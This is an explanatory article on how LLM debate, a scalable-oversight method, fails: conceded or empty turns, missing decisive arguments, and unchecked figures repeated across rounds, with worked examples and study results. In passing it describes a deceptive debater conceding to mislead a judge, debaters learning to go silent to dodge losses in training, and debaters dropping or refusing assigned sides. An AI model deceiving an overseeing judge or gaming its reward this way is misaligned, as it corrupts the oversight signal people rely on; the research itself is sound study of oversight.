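# How LLM debates fail: one-sided debates, missing arguments and errors carried between rounds

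## How an LLM debate works and what the verdict depends on

In an LLM debate, two large language models argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge decides between them based on what they wrote. The judge may be a person, but in many experiments it is a weaker language model. Researchers study debate mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably check alone.

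Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of training by human feedback. People can demonstrate easy tasks and can often recognise success at tasks they could not perform, such as a robot's backflip, but they would miss flaws in the answers to harder questions. A second model could point out those flaws, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticism of its own. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

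The verdict was meant to serve as a training signal. Copies of a model debate each other, the judge's verdict determines the reward, and after training the model can answer directly, without a debate. Wrong verdicts therefore do lasting damage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that false positives, verdicts that accept a wrong answer as correct, do more harm because they reinforce flawed reasoning, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

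### The central assumption

The proposal rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says instead that telling the truth is easier for the model than lying. This second version compares two strategies open to a single debater, whereas the original compares a liar with an opponent and so assumes that the opponent actually refutes the lies. Irving and colleagues treated their claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. They added that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot answer. Researchers usually meet this condition by using two copies of the same model.

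A little notation shows what the opponent contributes. Take a question q, an answer x from one debater (Alice), and a single reply y from the other (Bob). Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice after reading all three. Alice has a winning answer if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some answer survives every possible reply. But the judge never reads every possible reply. Bob supplies one, and the verdict agrees with the formula only if Bob finds the reply that would sink a bad answer. Longer debates alternate the two symbols, one for each turn. With perfect play and a number of turns that grows moderately with the size of the question, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory however long the computation takes. A judge who checks one answer with no opponent reaches only the class NP, which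 computer scientists believe to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, and real debaters do not play perfectly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say it remains unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power. They also note that in the classic protocols a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, whether or not the argument has one.

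"AI safety via debate" (2018) gives the example of a debate about the best holiday destination. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. Each reply changes the judge's preference, so the verdict depends on when the debate stops. The paper therefore proposes continuing until one debater expects no further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns. Most experiments instead fix the number of rounds in advance, which can end the debate while a good reply is still available.

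### One debate from question to verdict

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a debate format that many later experiments copy. The question concerns a science-fiction story of around 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question and two candidate answers. This gap in knowledge stands in for the gap in ability between a future model and its supervisor. Each debater is assigned a different answer to defend. In each of three rounds, both debaters read the earlier rounds and write an argument of at most 150 words. They can reason in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. The judge then reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words long, and picks an answer. In an interactive variant, the judge can also question the debaters between rounds.

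The turns here are simultaneous, so neither debater sees the other's argument for a round until the round is over. With sequential turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. Both closing arguments go unrebutted when turns are simultaneous, but only the second speaker's does when they are sequential. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference in how often judges were right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, still chose simultaneous turns, citing earlier evidence that sequential ones can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

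Who picks the sides matters more for the failures covered here. In the original proposal, both debaters choose freely and may even choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers, which guarantees disagreement but makes one model argue for something it may have been trained not to say. Carro and colleagues thought debaters tuned for truthfulness might converge on one position and merely word it differently, so they required each debater to reason consistently with its side. Kenton and colleagues also tried open debate, a halfway form in which one debater argues for the answer the same model gives when asked directly and the other argues for the opposite answer.

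### What researchers compare debate with

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, the judge may question it, and nobody opposes it. Researchers commonly run consultancy twice on each question, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so the consultant is trying to mislead the judge half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, so it is never forced to defend a wrong answer, but the judge still hears only one side. Direct answering, in which the judge model answers the question without help, is a harder baseline to beat. A debate can beat consultancy simply because unopposed consultants mislead judges, and still do no better than direct answering.

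In these comparisons, debate produced clear gains in some settings and none in others. The gains were most consistent when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

In the proposer-critic debates that Elasky and colleagues use, a proposer works out its own answer and defends it, and a critic says whether it agrees and argues for that view. The judge decides only whether the proposer's answer is correct, so both models can win or both can lose. Because the critic may agree, the transcript can contain no opposing case even when both models have followed their instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train their debaters instead of only prompting them, and tie the two rewards together. If a fraction r of the judge's votes goes to the solver of a mathematics problem, the critic receives 1 − r. Their judge rules only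 on the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still counts as a win.

### Judged debate and consensus debate

"Debate" also refers to a different procedure, consensus debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question independently, then repeatedly showed each copy the other answers and asked it to update its own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the general form, in which N models revise their answers over T rounds and the majority answer after the last round becomes the output. There is usually no separate judge.

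In one of Du and colleagues' illustrations, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy gets a total of 225 gems and another gets 595. After reading the second solution, the first copy adopts its figure of 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. In the next round it accepts 595, which is correct (175 + 140 + 280). The first copy improved by adopting the other copy's number, and it could have adopted a wrong one in the same way.

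Evidence from consensus debate does not automatically apply to judged debate, because the two procedures reward opposite behaviour. A consensus debate makes progress when models change their answers, but in the 2018 game changing an answer counts as a defeat. If Alice had responded to the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won. The outcome of a consensus debate also depends heavily on how easily the models give way. Du and colleagues found their models rather agreeable, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The outcome of a judged debate depends on a judge who took no part in the argument, so an experiment in which models talk each other into an error does not show whether a judge would accept that error from two debaters with opposed interests. Elasky and colleagues state the same limit on their own results. *Collaborative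 Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a hybrid protocol that keeps a judge but has the expert models seek agreement, or isolate the one point on which they cannot agree.

### The verdict as a chain of claims

A verdict depends on a chain of claims, in which the answer is right if certain things are true and each of those depends on others. Debaters seldom set out the whole structure. According to Buhl and colleagues, they typically focus on one branch, and the human judge rules only on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to a single inference. The debaters accept three premises about category theory, a branch of mathematics unknown to the judge, and disagree only over whether a fourth statement follows. The judge can settle that with elementary logic but cannot settle whether the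 premises are true, so the verdict relies on the debaters' agreement about them.

How much one false sub-claim matters depends on how the claims combine. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if a majority of the sound papers in a field support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds, the probability that it is misreported is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. Eleven independent picks would raise his chance of catching her above 95 per cent. Suppose instead that Alice claims only 50 papers out of 99. A single misreported paper would then reverse the majority, and Bob would have to examine all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues let Bob win outright if he shows that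 an argument is this fragile. Their guarantee still depends on Bob making the picks and the judge deciding the last sub-claim correctly.

Each link is a claim that may be asserted, challenged or checked. A claim is asserted if a debater has stated it and nobody has disputed it. It is challenged if the opponent has disputed it, which gives the judge two accounts to weigh. It is checked if somebody has compared it with something outside the debaters' own words, such as a source text or the output of a program. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, a tool marks each quotation that occurs in the story, and the judge is told to trust only those. The tool checks only the wording, so a marked quotation can still be irrelevant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a stricter rule for a person questioning a single model. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, each of which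 has a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, two agents disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the agents chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest agent won 88.9 per cent of the games. The experiment ensured that every revealed pixel was real, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show, whereas debaters who write prose can also invent evidence.

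An invented example shows where the chain of reasoning can fail. A clinic asks whether its refrigerator can hold the vaccine for a coming campaign. A proposer says it can, because 600 patients will come, each needs two doses, and the refrigerator holds 1,500 doses. On those figures, the campaign needs 1,200 doses, which leaves room for 300 more.

Suppose that 800 patients will come, so the clinic needs room for 1,600 doses, but the opponent concedes or its message arrives empty. The debate is then one-sided, and all three claims remain assertions. The judge is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, who hears only one side, although here the judge can at least see an empty turn.

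Suppose instead that the proposer's three figures are correct and the opponent vigorously disputes the attendance forecast for three rounds. The refrigerator already holds 500 doses of other vaccines, which leaves room for only 1,000 more, but neither debater mentions this. This is a missing argument, and nothing in the transcript shows that it is missing. The judge reads a vigorous debate and approves a plan that cannot work.

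The figure of 1,500 may itself be false, copied from the brochure for a larger model when this refrigerator holds 900. The proposer states it in round one as an unverified assumption. In round two the opponent argues for a higher forecast and uses the same figure to calculate that 700 patients would leave only 100 places free. By round three they are arguing over whether 100 places is a safe margin. Error propagation like this makes the number look confirmed, because the judge has read it from both sides, even though nobody has checked the label on the refrigerator.

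## When one debater stops arguing

In the first version of the clinic example, the opponent either conceded or sent an empty message. Both make the debate one-sided, but an opponent that concedes may have examined the plan and found nothing wrong with it. An empty message may come from a server timeout, which is unrelated to whether the plan is good.

### Why debaters stop

A model trained to be honest may refuse to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, which they call a self-defeating bias. The problem was worse on exam-style datasets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, because a wrong answer there is hard to argue for persuasively. A debater might invent a faulty solution to reach its assigned answer and then point out its own mistake. Long stories contain enough material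 to make some wrong answers look plausible, so Khan and colleagues used questions about stories. They also paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one, and concessions became rarer.

Concessions became more common again when a second model criticised each draft before the debater revised it. If the debater was defending the wrong answer, the critic could ask for improvements that no debater could make, such as better evidence for something that never happens in the story. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument. Concessions also spread to a further 3 per cent of the questions when Khan and colleagues reworded part of the consultant's prompt.

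A debater can also keep talking but stop defending its side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this when they debated 50 two-option questions in front of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On abstract algebra, college mathematics and conceptual physics, where the prompts cast them as experts, both debaters sometimes changed their answers midway, in some cases to one that was not among the options. In other cases, they admitted that their assigned answer was wrong and suggested working out the right one together. In one debate, Claude addressed a human evaluator directly, saying that it had been instructed to hold its position but, as a mathematician, had to admit a definite error. These three subjects supplied only 15 questions, too few to measure how often models behave this way.

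A debater that switches sides can distort the score as well as the argument. Suppose a problem has the options 12 and 18, and 18 is right. The debater assigned 12 notices the mistake in round two and argues for 18 from then on, more clearly than its opponent does. If the judge names that debater the winner, the software records a vote for 12 and counts an error, even though the judge found the right answer.

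In a proposer-critic debate, the critic may agree with the proposer, and its prompt may encourage this. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic in their 2026 training experiments. One was an instruction to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that matter. The other was an instruction to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The first prompt conflicts with the critic's reward, because a critic that confirms a correct solution and convinces the judge gets no reward. The second removes that conflict but makes objections less informative, because the critic is told to object to good and bad solutions alike.

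The remaining causes are technical. A message can arrive empty, break off in the middle, or lack the tags that mark which part the software should show the judge. If the tags are missing, the debater may have argued well in text that the judge never sees. Khan and colleagues accepted only arguments of 70 to 150 words, to stop judges from favouring the longer one. They generated three candidates for every argument they needed. If too few met the rules, they used one that did not, cut it to length and added a notice that the text was incomplete. This cut can remove a debater's main point if it comes at the end.

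### What a judge can infer from silence

Silence is evidence for a claim if opponents fall silent more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(silence if the claim is true) ÷ P(silence if the claim is false).

Suppose a judge gives even odds that the clinic's refrigerator can hold the vaccine, and opponents of this kind fall silent in 40 per cent of debates over true claims and 10 per cent of debates over false ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4, so if the opponent falls silent, the odds become 4 to 1 and the judge should put the probability of the claim at 80 per cent. A more sceptical judge who began at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at even odds. If the silence comes from a random technical fault, the two rates are equal and the ratio is 1, so neither judge should change their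 estimate.

Usually the judge cannot tell whether a blank is a concession or a fault. Suppose a fault wipes out 20 per cent of all messages, whether or not the claim is true, and in the remaining cases opponents concede at the rates above. The judge then sees a blank for 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52 per cent of true claims and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28 per cent of false ones. A judge who starts from even odds and sees a blank should put the probability that the claim is true at 65 per cent. A judge who treats every blank as a concession would be overconfident, putting it at 80 per cent.

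Silence can even count against the claim. An opponent with many objections to a bad plan may exceed its length limit and lose the whole message, which would make unreadable output more common in contested cases. If the opponent's message is lost in 30 per cent of debates over false claims and 10 per cent of debates over true ones, a judge who starts from even odds and sees no message should lower the probability that the claim is true to 25 per cent.

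The same calculation applies to a critic's agreement. If a critic endorses 90 per cent of correct answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, its endorsement raises a judge's confidence that an answer is correct from 50 to only 60 per cent. Agreement is especially weak evidence when one model is both solver and critic, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, because the model may miss as critic the errors it makes as solver.

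All these rates are invented. A judge could estimate real ones from earlier debates on questions with known answers, but the estimates would hold only for similar questions, models and prompts. If rewording part of a prompt can add concessions on 3 per cent of the questions, rates measured under an earlier wording may be wrong. Khan and colleagues also caution that training had made their models inclined to be honest, and that debate may not suit deceptive ones. A deceptive model might concede to a false answer to make the judge accept it, and the judge would then be wrong to treat the concession as evidence.

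Their sharpest warning is about a model that stops arguing whenever it is assigned the wrong side. Judges of such a model would be right 100 per cent of the time, but the protocol would still be useless on questions for which nobody has the answers and the model can't reliably supply them. Suppose the model picks the right answer to 60 per cent of a set of hard questions and stops arguing for any side that contradicts its pick. Both debaters are copies of this model and pick the same answer, so the only side still being argued is always the model's own answer. A judge who follows it will be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as if someone had asked the model once without a debate.

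Occasional concessions distort results in the same direction. In a hypothetical set of 100 debates, the debater on the wrong side concedes 20, and the judge gets all 20 right. The judge also gets 48 of the other 80 right, or 60 per cent. The reported accuracy is 68 per cent, although the judge was right in only 60 per cent of the debates that both sides argued. For this reason, Khan and colleagues advise researchers to improve debaters by raising their win rate on both sides of a question. Researchers who tune for judge accuracy may select debaters that concede more readily.

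### The rule on dropped arguments

In competitive debating, judges commonly treat an unanswered argument as conceded. This amounts to setting the ratio in the formula very high without measuring it. The convention makes sense in a contest because both teams have had their turn to speak and the judge is deciding who argued better. The judge of an LLM debate, however, is trying to find out which answer is true.

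Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models hold 60 three-round debates on policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. The debaters' prompt included the rule "Dropped arguments are considered conceded" and a warning that late replies to early arguments count for less. Debaters also had to quote the exact claim they were rebutting, which makes it easier to see which claims they left unanswered.

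The judges' prompt has a more cautious rule. The judge first assesses the logic and evidence of each dropped argument, ignoring the missing reply, and only then considers whether the lack of a reply seriously weakens the side that failed to give one. In the clinic example, the debaters' rule would settle the capacity of 1,500 doses as soon as the opponent left it unanswered. Under the judges' rule, the judge would first notice that the proposer gave no source for the figure. However, under the same prompt, judges must decide solely on the text of the debate, without outside knowledge, so a judge who recognised the refrigerator model would have to ignore its real capacity.

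It is unknown whether the cautious rule leads to better verdicts. Policy motions have no agreed correct answers to check verdicts against, and Prasad and Nguyen found their panel of six AI judges unreliable. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7 per cent, although the motions were meant to be balanced. Prasad and Nguyen therefore did not base their main findings on the verdicts.

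Those findings about the debaters' confidence give another reason to doubt the convention. After each speech, every model privately bet on its own chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches to 83.3 per cent after the last ones, and in 61.7 per cent of the debates both sides ended up putting their chances at 75 per cent or more. The convention is based on the assumption that a debater leaves an argument unanswered because it has no answer, but a debater that misjudges its position this badly may have had a good answer and not realised that it needed to give it.

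### How judges do when they hear one case

Most of the evidence on one-sided debates comes from consultancy. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, human judges gave 953 verdicts, of which 161 were wrong. They were right in 78 per cent of consultancies and 88 per cent of debates. The gap was larger for language models judging the same protocols, which were right in 54 per cent of consultancies and 76 per cent of debates. Without help, people were right 60 per cent of the time and language models 48 per cent.

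Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a person to a wrong verdict. In 74 per cent of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant that was defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. In 14 per cent, the judge accepted the consultant's answer although it offered no plausible evidence. Many judges asked sensible questions, but when a question brought out nothing new, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or none existed. A second debater with access to the story would have had a reason to quote any evidence the consultant left out.

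Debates had a milder version of the same problem. In 26 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer kept debating but did not adequately answer its opponent's arguments, so the judge heard only one side on the points that mattered.

A lone consultant may also mislead judges more as it becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several drafts and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when both debaters used this method, but less accurate when a consultant did. The method increased consultants' persuasiveness most when they defended wrong answers.

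Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as both debater and consultant. They recruited 507 people across five conditions. Each participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, then followed a debate or a consultancy and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy in the consultancy group barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

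The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished nine points ahead. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance alone could produce a nine-point gap between groups of that size. The result is better evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes than it is for any precise estimate of how much worse a single case is.

The effect of hearing only one side is easier to see when the judges are language models. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about each topic and measured its accuracy on a more specific question before and after each protocol.

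| Belief given to the judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

A consultant arguing alone moved judges away from their starting belief, whether that belief was true or false. Consultants argued for the wrong statement half the time, so judges who started with true beliefs lost accuracy and judges who started with false ones gained some. Debate left both groups slightly more attached to their starting beliefs. If one debater stopped arguing and a similar judge heard only the other side, its verdict would probably move towards that side, whether that side was right or wrong.

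Without an implanted belief, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent after consultancy and from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent after debate, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Other models' results varied widely after debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, so we cannot tell from these results whether other models would handle a single case any better.

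### How an abandoned debate differs from a consultancy

A consultancy is an imperfect model of a debate in which one debater stops arguing partway through. In a consultancy, the experimenter leaves out the opponent from the start, whichever answer is true, so the opponent's absence isn't evidence for either answer. But if debaters tend to give up on false answers, a debater's silence in an abandoned debate may be strong evidence that its answer is false.

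The transcripts differ too. Khan and colleagues allowed consultants twice as many words per argument as debaters, to keep the total length equal. If a debater stops after round one, the judge has less text overall, but it includes that debater's opening argument. The remaining debater may spend two more rounds attacking that argument without a reply. The judge's questions in a consultancy also seem to help, since Khan and colleagues found that consultants with the wrong answer became less persuasive over additional rounds of questioning. These differences have opposing effects, so the 22 per cent error rate could be too high or too low for abandoned debates.

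Khan and colleagues' method for selecting arguments incidentally provides something closer to a direct test. To score a draft, they showed it to GPT-4-Turbo next to a dummy reply that gave no argument and merely asserted that the opponent's own answer was best and the other side was wrong. In the one example they print, GPT-4-Turbo gave the argued answer a probability of 99.98 per cent after one draft and 95.4 per cent after a weaker draft. Two drafts from one debate are weak evidence, and Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo overconfident as a judge in general. Still, these high probabilities are consistent with the worry that a judge reading a one-sided transcript will make no allowance for the missing reply.

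Kenton and colleagues compare a solver trained with a critic to one trained without, but the judges read different solutions because the two kinds of training produce different solvers. In none of these experiments did researchers delete one side's later turns from finished debates and show judges both versions, so the evidence on debates abandoned midway is indirect.

### Repairs and their limits

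Khan and colleagues forbade debaters to concede, repeated the assigned answer in the instructions, and allowed debaters to ignore any criticism that would undermine their case. These measures reduced concessions in the story debates, but their attempts to solve the problem through prompting failed on datasets such as MMLU. A successful ban also makes judging harder when the debater on the wrong side would have conceded, because the judge has to recognise a weak argument as weak instead of reading a concession.

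The ban has to apply to both debaters because, outside an experiment, nobody knows which one is on the wrong side and needs to be told to hold firm. Khan and colleagues add that a model is more likely to give up if its prompt reveals that its answer is wrong, and that different prompts might make the two debaters behave differently enough for the judge to notice.

Experimenters can rerun a failed turn, which works well for random faults. If one message in ten fails, three independent attempts will all fail only once in a thousand times. Rerunning works badly when the question itself causes the failure. A debater that refuses to defend a particular answer 90 per cent of the time will refuse on all three attempts in 73 per cent of cases. And if experimenters discard concessions and rerun the turn until the model argues, they are in effect banning it from conceding.

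Telling the judge why a turn is missing lets it use whatever information the silence carries. In the earlier example with mixed causes, an unexplained blank justified a belief of 65 per cent. A judge who learns that the message was lost to a fault should return to 50 per cent, and one who learns that the opponent conceded should go to 80. The explanation has to be accurate, but the software that runs a debate may record only that no usable text arrived. The judge also has to act on the explanation, and the LLM judges in Khan and colleagues' study sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

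Letting the judge reject both debaters can also help. If the judge must choose between them, the one still arguing wins almost by default. Elasky and colleagues have the judge mark each debater correct or incorrect separately. In one of their debates, the judge marked both incorrect, each with a confidence of 0.70. This option lets the judge reject an unsupported answer that nobody opposed, but it doesn't require the judge to check the answer first.

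The last option is to void the debate. This prevents an unopposed case from producing a verdict, but it leaves the question unanswered and changes which debates remain in the results. In the example of 100 debates, voiding the 20 concessions lowers the measured accuracy from 68 to 60 per cent, which is a better estimate of the judge's accuracy when both debaters argue. If the missing turns come mainly from hard, contested questions, voiding those debates leaves mostly easy ones and overstates the judge's accuracy. In training, a debater could also learn to avoid likely losses by sending nothing, unless silence reduces its reward.

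## When the decisive argument is never made

Both debaters can speak in every round and still leave out the argument that would have settled the question. In the clinic example, they disputed the attendance forecast, but neither mentioned the 500 doses of other vaccines in the refrigerator. Sometimes the debater who needs the missing fact never finds it or has no turn left to present it. In other debates, both answers are wrong, so neither debater argues for the right one.

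### Too few turns for the facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debates with limited room. In the simplest version, which they call feature debate, the world is a long list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of a function f that depends on some of those facts. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 or 0. Both debaters know every fact. They announce their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same moment and then take turns revealing one fact each until both have revealed N. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the facts and updates them correctly. If the judge's final estimate of f is f̂, the first debater scores

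|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second scores the same amount with the opposite sign. A debater therefore does best by announcing an answer close to the judge's final estimate, which may or may not be close to the truth.

Debaters in this model don't lie, because the judge can check one fact per debate and a debater who misreported a fact would lose once the opponent pointed it out. A debater can mislead only by choosing what to reveal, as in the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues.

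If f depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them by itself, and the judge's estimate will then equal the truth whatever the opponent does. Both debaters can foresee this, so both announce the true answer. With N + 1 relevant facts, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can reach 1, the largest possible value, and on some questions it averages 1/2, which is no better than answering "fifty-fifty" without a debate.

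Suppose a plan works only if four conditions hold, and all four do. The judge gives each condition an independent probability p of holding, and each debater can reveal one fact in each of three turns. The honest debater reveals that three of the conditions hold. Its opponent reveals only irrelevant facts, so the judge has to guess the fourth condition and ends with f̂ = p. If p is 0.5, the judge is undecided. If p is 0.1, the judge gives a sound plan a 10 per cent chance of working, and a debater who announced 0 beats one who announced 1 by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. Debaters who foresee this will both announce 0.1. The debate had room for six facts and the judge needed only four, but the honest debater had to supply all four alone in three turns.

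A more sophisticated judge might notice that the opponent never named a condition that failed, even though naming one would have won the debate. The judge in the model ignores this because it treats the revealed facts as if the debaters hadn't chosen them to persuade it.

Other questions make the judge's opinion swing. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the four conditions hold, and the judge gives each condition a 10 per cent chance of holding. All four hold, so the right answer is no. At first, the judge puts the probability of an odd number at 30 per cent. As the debaters reveal one by one that the conditions hold, the estimate moves to 76, 18, 90 and finally 0 per cent. If the debate stopped after the third condition, the judge would be 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

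Because the last speaker gains so much in debates like this, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a test. If the debaters' scores change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But the test can't detect every omission. In the example of the sound plan, the judge ends at p whichever debater speaks first, so reversing the order wouldn't reveal the problem.

A dishonest debater can also use up its opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. At the clinic, the dishonest debater might reveal that the power will be off during the campaign, and the honest debater would then have to use a turn to reveal that the building has a generator. Before anyone mentions either fact, the two cancel out in the judge's estimate. Once the problem is revealed, the estimate drops to zero until the fix is revealed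 too. For some questions in the model, answering one such objection takes several turns, which leaves the honest debater fewer turns for its own case.

Debate does better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, as when a buyer weighs the advantages and drawbacks of a car. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed ratio, so the order does not matter and each debater leads with its strongest evidence. A short debate can still go wrong. Suppose the judge starts from even odds, the honest debater has ten facts that each double the odds in its favour, and the other debater has two facts that each divide them by eight. A judge who heard all twelve would reach odds of 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1, and put the honest answer at 94 per cent. With three turns each, the odds are 8 to 64 and the judge puts it at 11 per cent, even though none of the facts left out is decisive by itself.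 The honest debater needs seven turns to come out ahead.

The main advantage of debating in prose is that one sentence can cover many facts, and the model leaves this out. The honest debater could claim that all four conditions hold and challenge its opponent to name one that fails, and the judge would need to check only that one. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate. These claims save turns, but they also make the verdict depend on whether the opponent can find the flaw in a false claim. The model assumes that debaters know every fact and play perfectly, so it cannot show how often real debaters miss such flaws.

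### Evidence that debaters had and did not use

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them members of a university debate team. They argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, a setting that Khan and colleagues later used with language models. Human judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged what had gone wrong. The table compares their main tags with the closest ones from Khan and colleagues. All the figures are shares of the wrong verdicts in debates, and they add up to more than 100 per cent because one verdict can have several tags.

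| What went wrong | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The debater with the right answer used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| That debater did not answer its opponent adequately | 21% | 26% |
| The judge overlooked or misread something in the debate | 38% | 25% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | Rounds fixed at three |
| The judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | Rounds fixed at three |

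The numbers are much smaller as shares of all debates. The percentages from Michael and colleagues fit 24 wrong verdicts, so poor use of evidence contributed to about 11 of them, or 7 per cent of the 154 debates. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates, and two thirds of that is 8 per cent. Inadequate replies contributed to errors in about 3 per cent of debates in both studies.

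Khan and colleagues found that debaters often failed to quote a passage from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Debaters also repeated quotations from earlier rounds when they could have presented new ones. In debates that Michael and colleagues ran, 35 per cent of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters. Judges also rated GPT-4 lower than people for engaging with the opponent's arguments, at 1.6 against 2.5 on a five-point scale.

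Khan and colleagues tagged 26 per cent of the wrong verdicts as cases where the answer was hard to prove by quotation. In 14 per cent, the right answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. In such cases a debater may have a good argument but no passage that states it, while its opponent can quote a sentence that seems to support the wrong answer.

The judges in the earlier study caused some of the omissions because they decided when to end the debate. A judge who stops after the opening statements has heard two cases and no rebuttal. One who stops right after changing sides gives nobody a chance to challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues penalised judges for each extra round to encourage efficiency, but the penalty was small, about the same as for lowering the probability given to the right answer from 83 to 80 per cent. They suggest requiring one more round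 after the opening statements and after any change of mind. This would prevent both kinds of early stopping, though the extra round might still not produce the missing reply.

We can't tell from these tags how much an omission raises the risk of a wrong verdict, because nobody tagged omissions in debates that the judge got right. Debaters surely overlooked evidence in those debates too. Omissions by debaters defending wrong answers also make debate look better than it is. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because these debaters missed strategies that would have worked.

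### When neither debater has the right answer

In both of those studies, the experimenters made sure that one of the two answers was right. This isn't possible when the right answer is unknown, and if both answers are wrong, a judge who must pick one will be wrong however carefully it reads. If a judge is right in 88 per cent of debates that include the right answer, but 20 per cent of debates don't include it, the judge's overall accuracy falls to about 70 per cent.

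Elasky and Nakasako tested this situation in 2026 with programming tasks. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and defended it over two rounds, and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged the result. Automated tests determined which programs were correct. The judge could accept one program, both or neither, so a correct verdict was always possible. Elasky and Nakasako compared these debates with a form of consultancy in which each model defended its own program without replying to the other. In a third condition, the judge saw only the two programs.

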